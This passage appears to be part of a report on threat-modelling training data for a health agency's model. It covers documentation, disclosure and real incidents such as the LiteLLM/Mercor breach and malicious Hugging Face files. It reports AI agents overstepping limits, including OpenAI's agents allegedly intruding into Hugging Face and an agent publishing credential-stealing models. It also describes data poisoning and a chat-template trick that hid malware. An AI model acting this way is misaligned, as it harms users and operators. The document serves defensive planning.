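*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited licence information for 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. Hugging Face gave no licence for 69% of them. After searching papers and code repositories, the reviewers could find no licence for only 31%. So the information often existed but was missing from the page where most people would look.

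The paper reports that Hugging Face's labels were too permissive in 27% of cases. That figure includes many datasets with no label at all, so it isn't the error rate for filled fields. The published counts allow a closer estimate. Hugging Face had a licence label for 569 of the datasets:

| What the reviewers found | Datasets | Share of the 569 |
|---|---|---|
| A licence in the same category as the label | 260 | 46% |
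| A licence in a different category | 134 | 24% |
| No licence for the data | 175 | 31% |

Reviewers confirmed fewer than half of the filled-in licence labels. The number of real conflicts may be lower than they reported, because they counted OpenAI's terms of use as a ban on commercial use, and it is disputed whether that ban applies to people who didn't generate the data themselves. The figures are also from 2023. The errors seem to have been mostly honest, because contributors often mistook the licence for a project's code for a licence covering its data. However, someone who wants to hide the origin of poisoned data would have a reason to make the same errors on purpose.

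Licence errors suggest that a field nobody checks can be wrong very often, even when lying brings no benefit. However, we can't use them to estimate how often security fields are wrong.

Information also disappears when people reuse data. Mahari and colleagues found that the original sources were often lost after several rounds of repackaging, and volunteers had to read about 500 papers to recover them. Jewitt and colleagues traced copyright notices from datasets to models to applications. Only 28% of models trained on a dataset with a proper licence and notice kept the notice, and only 6% of applications kept it when they used a model that had both.

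The public question set that the agency's engineer found may have been through several such steps. Its card may name only the university that packaged the final version, even if some answers were copied from a supplement seller's forum. The agency should ask for the original sources before using the set, and should not use it if nobody can supply them.

### A proposal to add security fields

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* proposes adding security to the existing templates. Model cards would get a tenth section, covering the incentives for attackers, the sources of the training data and any filtering, the protections applied to the model, limits on queries, and the results of security tests. Datasheets would get four new questions:

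- Does the dataset's purpose put it at greater risk of attack?
- Did the creators take measures against attacks when they processed the data?
- Is there a list of known successful attacks on the dataset and of malicious access to it?
- Will the dataset receive security updates?

The question about past attacks is the most useful, since a buyer can't discover a break-in at a supplier by looking at the files. But a supplier that never looked for attacks can truthfully report none, which is also the weakness of a certificate that data is free of known compromise. The agency could therefore also ask how the supplier looked.

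The four questions also don't cover some of the most important information missing from the original datasheet, such as who can change the data, whether each item has a hash, and how quickly the maintainer will warn users.

The proposal rests on a literature review, and nobody has yet tested whether the new fields help. The review also mistakenly lists citations among the sections that developers most often fill in. Its source for this, Liang and colleagues, found them in only 14.4% of cards.

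The paper suggests that an organisation could test the new documentation by making it compulsory for some employees, attacking their systems and their colleagues' systems in the same ways, and comparing the results. If the organisation chose the employees at random, this would be much better evidence than another count of completed documentation fields.

The bigger worry, as the paper acknowledges, is that developers may not answer the new questions. Those who leave the limitations section blank will probably leave a security section blank too. The agency can require answers from its contractor, which it is paying. It can't require them from developers who give their models away, but it can prefer developers who have provided them.

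### How much to disclose

Security fields in documentation can also help attackers. The National Cyber Security Centre lists minimising an adversary's knowledge as a principle of secure design, since reconnaissance is often the first stage of an attack. It warns about publishing too much detail on training data, architecture and performance, and about naming the parent model.

The centre recommends reviewing all material before publication, including marketing material, privacy policies and academic papers. Security staff, developers and non-technical experts should weigh the benefits to the organisation of publishing against how the information could help an attacker. Non-technical staff also need training. At the health agency, a press release is the most likely way for the base model's name to be disclosed.

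Advocates of transparency reply that people can't judge a dataset they know nothing about. Gebru and colleagues argue that creators must be forthcoming so that users can choose suitable data and avoid misusing it. Participants in research by Pushkarna and colleagues considered known gaps in a dataset as important as known facts. A hospital that runs the agency's model and learns that a health site was hijacked needs to know whether that site was in the training data.

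The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Pushkarna and colleagues accept that too much transparency can expose a system to attackers. The centre recommends recording how a team collected its data, how sensitive the data is, who maintains it and what its limits are, and it expects good documentation to make shared datasets more trustworthy. It also admits that many details of working models are already public.

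Neither side measured how much a published datasheet helps an attacker. The centre cites two attacks that relied on public information, but neither targeted training data. One evaded an email security product, and the other copied a language model.

How much secrecy helps depends on what the attacker would do with the information, and when. The list of 400 websites is very valuable to a supplement seller before the scraper runs. Afterwards, the seller can't use it to change what the scraper has already copied, although the list would help again if the agency planned to scrape the same sites next year. The parent model's name stays useful to an attacker for as long as the agency runs the model. The number of pages a pharmacist read is useful to a buyer at any time, and an attacker would learn little from it that they couldn't guess.

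### One datasheet in three versions

The centre suggests giving different users different amounts of detail about a model's output. A system administrator looking for a fault, for example, needs more than a member of the public. The agency can do the same with its datasheet for the web pages. In the table below, the customer is a hospital that runs the agency's model.

| Field | Public version | Customer version | Internal version |
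|---|---|---|---|
| Source | About 2 million articles from 400 health sites that a pharmacist approved | The list of sites, once scraping has finished | Address, time and hash of every page |
| Collection dates | Month and year | Dates for each site | Exact times, with the scraper's log |
| Who could change the data | Website publishers; a small agency team | Job roles with permission to edit, and which changes need a second person's approval | Account names and a log of every change |
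| Checks | How many pages a pharmacist read, and how many contained errors | The kinds of filter used, with test results | Filter settings and the pages that failed |
| Known weaknesses | No reliable check for backdoors | Weaknesses that the hospital has to manage itself | Weaknesses that the team hasn't fixed yet |
| Past attacks | Confirmed attacks, after the team has dealt with them | Notice within 24 hours of confirmation | Suspicions and investigation notes |
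| Reporting errors | An email address and a list of corrections | A phone number that somebody answers at night | The name of whoever is on duty |

The public version gives a role instead of a person's name wherever possible, partly because the centre warns about putting owners' personal details in public records.

A blank field in the public version would be ambiguous. Pushkarna and colleagues found that readers want to know whether a publisher is withholding information or doesn't have it. The agency should therefore write "withheld" or "unknown" in every field it would otherwise leave blank. A buyer can then see where the agency lacks information, and an attacker who reads "withheld" learns only that the agency has a record.

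The agency should assume that the customer version will leak eventually, since a hospital has many employees and one of them might be an attacker. Anything that would be dangerous for an attacker to know belongs only in the internal version. The agency could also publish a hash of the internal version each time it changes, so that after an incident an investigator could check that nobody had rewritten the document to make the team look better.

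The agency may not be able to hide from a customer which base model it used. If it gives the hospital a copy of its model and the base model has a common permissive licence, the agency has to pass on the licence text and copyright notice, which will often be enough to identify the base model.

### Recording the evidence for each field

These versions, signed or not, are useless if the entries are false. An audit that counts filled fields can encourage false entries, because the easiest way to raise the score is to write something plausible. A language model can now produce a fluent datasheet from the agency's two-page proposal in a few seconds.

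*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) uses a better method to audit the UCR archive, a collection of datasets for testing classifiers. The auditors tagged every value with the kind of evidence behind it, such as a passage in a source document, a calculation on the data files or their own inference. If they found no answer, they wrote "unknown" or "undocumented" and noted what was missing. They counted a fluent but unsupported account of a dataset's origin as a defect.

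The agency can tag its own datasheet in the same way. The figure "2 million pages" comes from a calculation, so a program can repeat it. The claim "A pharmacist approved every site" comes from a document, and an assessor can ask to see 400 dated approvals. "The publishers have no reason to lie about doses" is only an inference, and the supplement seller is a good reason to doubt it.

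## Incidents involving training data, data suppliers and project documents

Reports of real incidents need the same evidence tags as a datasheet because they usually mix a company's admissions with claims by thieves, lawyers or security vendors.

### A storage link that opened too much

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers put a link on the code-sharing site GitHub so that other people could download image-recognition models. The link carried its own permissions, so it needed no password, and it mistakenly gave access to the entire storage account instead of only the models. In June 2023, the security company Wiz found 38 terabytes of private files behind the link, including backups of two employees' computers that contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the link also let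 people overwrite and delete files. An attacker could have replaced the models with files that run malicious code when loaded.

Microsoft (2023) confirmed the exposure of the backups and messages, and said that no customer data was involved. CPO Magazine's *Data Leak by Microsoft AI Researchers Exposes 38TB of Private Internal Data* points out that Microsoft didn't say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. Microsoft may not know, because according to Wiz, its cloud service keeps only summary figures by default, for up to 93 days, and the link worked for almost three years.

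The trust boundary here was between the public and Microsoft's internal storage, and the researchers presumably assumed that only the models were on the public side. A planner could have had someone try the link from outside the company to find out what else the account held and whether a stranger could write to it.

Microsoft had two more chances to notice the problem. The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021, and the next day somebody extended it to 2051. Microsoft's scanner also flagged the link, but the company mistook the warning for a false alarm.

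Microsoft now advises customers to make such links expire within an hour, which is impractical for a public download that people may want weeks later. Wiz's advice to keep shared files in a separate storage account is more useful. The health agency may lend its model to a hospital, so it plans to put only the released files in a separate account and share them through a read-only link. It also plans to review its threat model whenever anyone creates or renews such a link.

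### Project instructions that anyone could open

Scale AI supplies labelled data to large AI companies. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that the company was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider's reporters read thousands of pages in 85 documents, which contained instructions, training data and other project material. At least seven were confidential instruction manuals for Google, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, and some were editable.

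The report shows that the files were open, but not that a rival read them or anyone changed them. Scale AI treated unpublished links as if they were passwords, but contractors join and leave, and any of them can forward a link.

A Scale AI client could have tested the security of its documents by asking for the link to its own instructions and opening it in a browser that wasn't logged in. It would have learned more this way than by asking Scale AI whether the documents were secure, since the answer would probably have been reassuring. The health agency can run the same test with its contractor on the first day.

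The editable files are the more serious problem for the agency, because a changed guideline can affect many answers. The agency's plan to tag each answer with its guideline version helps only if workers read the agency's own copy. If the contractor pastes the guidelines into its own document, the tags will point to a version that the workers didn't follow.

### From a security scanner to a data supplier

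Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for customers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In 2026, it suffered a breach that began in software another company used to look for security flaws.

That software was Trivy, and the company was LiteLLM, which makes a free library for connecting programs to AI services. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe three causes. All the steps of the automated release system shared one environment, the keys for publishing new versions were stored there permanently, and the company had not pinned Trivy to an exact version. When a compromised copy of Trivy ran, attackers obtained the keys, and on 24 March they published two malicious versions of the library.

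Those versions were available for about 40 minutes. *Malicious Code Found in LiteLLM PyPI Release 1.82.8* (ypyl, 2026) reports that developers download the library nearly 97 million times a month. That is about 90,000 downloads in an average 40 minutes, although some would have been of older versions. The malicious code collected passwords and keys from the computers it reached.

Much of what people have said about Mercor's part in this is still unconfirmed:

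| Statement | Who made it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The LiteLLM attack affected Mercor, "one of thousands of companies" | Mercor, to Fortune | Confirmed |
| OpenAI is investigating but has not paused its projects with Mercor | OpenAI | Confirmed in April 2026 |
| Meta has paused its work with Mercor indefinitely | Press reports | Reported; Meta made no public comment |
| Thieves took about four terabytes, including source code | Lapsus$, an extortion gang | Claim; the gang published samples |
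| The breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft | A former or current user's lawsuit | Allegation |
| Leaked naming conventions helped outsiders use an unreleased Anthropic model | Halborn, a security company | Allegation |

The first and fourth rows come from Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, and the last from Halborn's *Explained* (2026). The others come from The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which dates the malicious packages to 27 March, but LiteLLM's timeline gives 24 March. A team that searched its installation logs for 27 March could have found nothing and wrongly concluded that it was safe.

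The assets at risk were customers' datasets and documents describing how those customers select and label data. Mercor's customers had to trust Mercor, the makers of its software, and the makers of the tools behind that software. A planner at Meta could have asked what Mercor would hold, for how long, and what a competitor could learn from it. The answers would have been useful whatever the route of the attack, and no planner could reasonably have predicted that it would start in a security scanner.

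The health agency therefore decides to give each worker only the guidelines for the medicines they write about. Its contract will require the contractor to delete its copies of the answers 30 days after the agency accepts them, so a thief who breaks in later will find much less.

Pinning software to fixed versions would also have helped. People who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, escaped the attack because the image used fixed versions, according to a company statement reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026). Pinning also delays security fixes, so someone has to review the versions periodically. Using less software is even simpler. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages, including a library from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM avoided that attack because it had never used the library,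 according to its *Security Update* (2026).

Buyers shouldn't rely on a supplier's fear of losing business to keep it careful. By July, Mercor was in talks that would double its valuation to $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*).

In a newer case that also began with stolen credentials, somebody obtained images of Uber drivers' licences in October 2026 from Fireworks AI, one of Uber's AI suppliers. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a driver alleges that Fireworks failed to protect the images properly. According to the complaint, Fireworks reported that the intruder had reached API keys and tokens belonging to some customer accounts. The driver had uploaded his licence to prove his identity, so the incident may have nothing to do with training, but the agency's fine-tuning company would hold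 patient records under a similar arrangement.

### Files that do more than they seem to

Some dataset and model files run code when a program opens them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) reported that a malicious dataset had run code this way on the site's processing system. The intruder then gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets.

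The boundary between uploaded files and the processing system was obvious, and STRIDE's "elevation of privilege" category covers this threat directly. A planner would have found the weakness by asking whether anything in a dataset could run when opened, and then having an engineer check how the loading software worked. The agency should open outside datasets on a machine that holds no passwords and cannot access the patient records.

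AI agents with broad permissions have also caused harm without an outside attacker, so planners should include agents that nobody has hijacked in their list of adversaries. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, OpenAI's agents carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, and OpenAI is being sued over it but calls the lawsuit meritless.

Other attackers put malicious files on the site. In May 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy of OpenAI's "Privacy Filter" that stole passwords and keys. AI Shield Daily's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Delivers Infostealer Malware* (2026) reports that it had briefly topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), the tool was supposed to remove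 private information from datasets before training. A careful team at the hospital might well have run it for this purpose on the computer that held the patient records.

CipherWatch treats the 244,000 downloads as 244,000 people who ran the program. The number of victims could be far lower, because programs also download files automatically and one person can download the same file many times. The tool's popularity and its use of OpenAI's name were weak reasons to trust it. Users could have followed a link from OpenAI's own website instead.

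A scan on 26 November 2026 found malicious models in GGUF, a common format for compressed models, in five of about 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. They had 2,428 downloads in total. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) also treats downloads as victims in its title. The rate is about one in 650,000, but it is higher among repositories that contain GGUF files, since most don't. The count also leaves out anything the site had already removed. The fake Privacy Filter alone had about 100 times as many downloads as the five models together, so the number of malicious repositories is a poor measure of the danger.

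In the largest campaign Düzgün found, the attacker hid a Windows program in the part of the model file after the model's data, which model-loading software never reads. The attacker later changed the template that wraps a user's messages so that the model would begin its answers with a command that unpacks the program. A team that inspected the template when it chose the model could have downloaded the changed file later without noticing.

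This weakens the agency's planned response to row M3, which compares the base model's hash with the publisher's. If the publisher is the attacker, the two hashes will match. The agency should also record its own hash when it inspects the model, and use only the copy it inspected from then on. The file format matters too, because the loader for Safetensors, another common format, rejects files with extra data at the end. Safetensors models still come with templates, which somebody has to read.

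Detection is sometimes quick. On 24 November, the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing models that stole credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victim, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent was easy to catch because it had tested its first model on its own machine and published its operator's keys.

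### False text that reached chatbots

None of these attackers is known to have altered training data to change how a model behaves. The best-known case of false text reaching chatbots is an experiment. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and colleagues invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in fake papers, one of which included the sentence "this entire paper is made up". According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, ChatGPT and other chatbots then suggested the condition to people who described sore eyes and pink eyelids.

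This shows that planted medical text can reach the public through a released product, but not that it got there through training. Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease* reports that the chatbots began repeating the text within weeks. Developers usually take much longer to collect data and train a new model, which suggests that the chatbots found the text through live web searches.

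The fake papers also fooled three researchers in India, who cited them in a medical journal that later retracted their article, according to *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*. The same mistake could appear on the agency's approved websites. Comparing doses with the leaflets wouldn't catch an invented disease, because no leaflet mentions it. The agency could add a program that looks up every disease name in an official medical classification and sends any that aren't listed to the pharmacist.

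Other people plant false text to do harm. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group about data poisoning gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, and that misinformation groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Again, the error appeared in a search product, so it doesn't establish that anyone's training data was poisoned. But the Reddit group is evidence that some people have a motive, which the start-up staff doubted.

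### Leaks, supplier breaches and poisoning compared

| Kind of incident | Cases | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed access | Microsoft's storage link; Scale AI's documents | Outsiders found the open files and reported them |
| Breach at a supplier | Mercor; Fireworks AI | The companies involved confirmed it or notified people |
| Malicious dataset or model file | Hugging Face's intrusion; the fake Privacy Filter; the GGUF models; JFrog's find | The target or a security researcher detected it |
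| False text repeated by an AI product | Bixonimania; the rabies story | Researchers or journalists described it |
| Poisoned training data shown to have changed a released model | None of the cases above | |

Four of these cases involve exposed access or a supplier breach, and none is a confirmed case of poisoned training data in a released model. The closest match elsewhere in the evidence is sabotage by labelling staff, which an anonymous respondent described to Grosse and colleagues. Planners have good reason to take leaks seriously, but they can't use this table to judge the relative danger of poisoning, because it covers a few prominent cases and poisoning is much harder to notice than a leak.

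Public reports can understate how common poisoning is relative to leaks, because a thief who wants a ransom has to tell the victim about the theft, while someone who plants a backdoor gains by keeping quiet. Suppose there were 100 leaks and 100 successful poisonings in a year. If half of the leaks became public but only one poisoning in 50 did, people would hear about 50 leaks and two poisonings, and leaks would look 25 times as common. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so this arithmetic doesn't show that poisoning is common.

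Based on the incidents, the agency raises the likelihood that a thief copies the hospital records (row M4) from 3 to 4, because the fine-tuning company will hold a second copy. It does not change any other score, including those for poisoning. It also asks for the price of running the fine-tuning on its own machines.

### Disclosure and hindsight

Even leaks often go unreported. The LiteLLM attack affected more than 2,500 organisations, according to OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary. Yet on 1 April, eight days after the attack, Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) described Mercor's disclosure as the first confirmed one by a victim. Some of the other victims may not have known they were affected. The attack was discovered partly by luck, because a developer noticed the malicious code only after an installation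 ran out of control and failed.

Companies that do disclose an incident choose what to include. Mercor confirmed the breach but didn't answer questions about what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken. The gang has a reason to exaggerate, since it can demand a larger ransom for a larger theft. Security companies also benefit from alarming numbers, and the plaintiffs' lawyers from a long list of victims.

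Early accounts of an incident can be wrong even when they are honest. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the July intrusion, the datasets and the role of some third parties. A team that adds an incident to its threat register should note the date of the account it used and check for corrections.

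Researchers can look for leaks without waiting for a company to report them. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos sent AI services about 2 million prompts with unique web addresses and fake credentials hidden in them. Strangers visited the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The agency could put a different unused web address in each supplier's copy of its guidelines. A visit to one of these addresses would suggest which copy had leaked, though a lack of visits wouldn't prove that a copy was safe.

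All these incidents look easier to prevent in hindsight than they were. The agency's STRIDE analysis had 97 boxes, and the team had to consider all of them without knowing which would matter. Somebody who reads about a leak afterwards looks only at the box that mattered and wonders how the team could have missed it.

A fairer test of whether a threat was foreseeable is whether people had acted on it before the incident. Both Microsoft and LiteLLM knew about the general threat. Microsoft's scanner for dangerous storage links found the link involved, but the company failed to follow up the warning. LiteLLM had pinned the software in its Docker image, but not the scanner in its release system. After the attack, LiteLLM set up a group to build threat models and audit its release process, but a threat model would have helped only if somebody had used it to check that scanner.

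Mercor hasn't said publicly what it had considered beforehand, so outsiders can't apply this test to it. The health agency can make the test possible for its own project by keeping dated copies of its register, including the threats it rejected and why. If a supplier leaks the guidelines next year, an investigator could then tell whether the team never thought of the threat, accepted it, or planned a response that nobody carried out.
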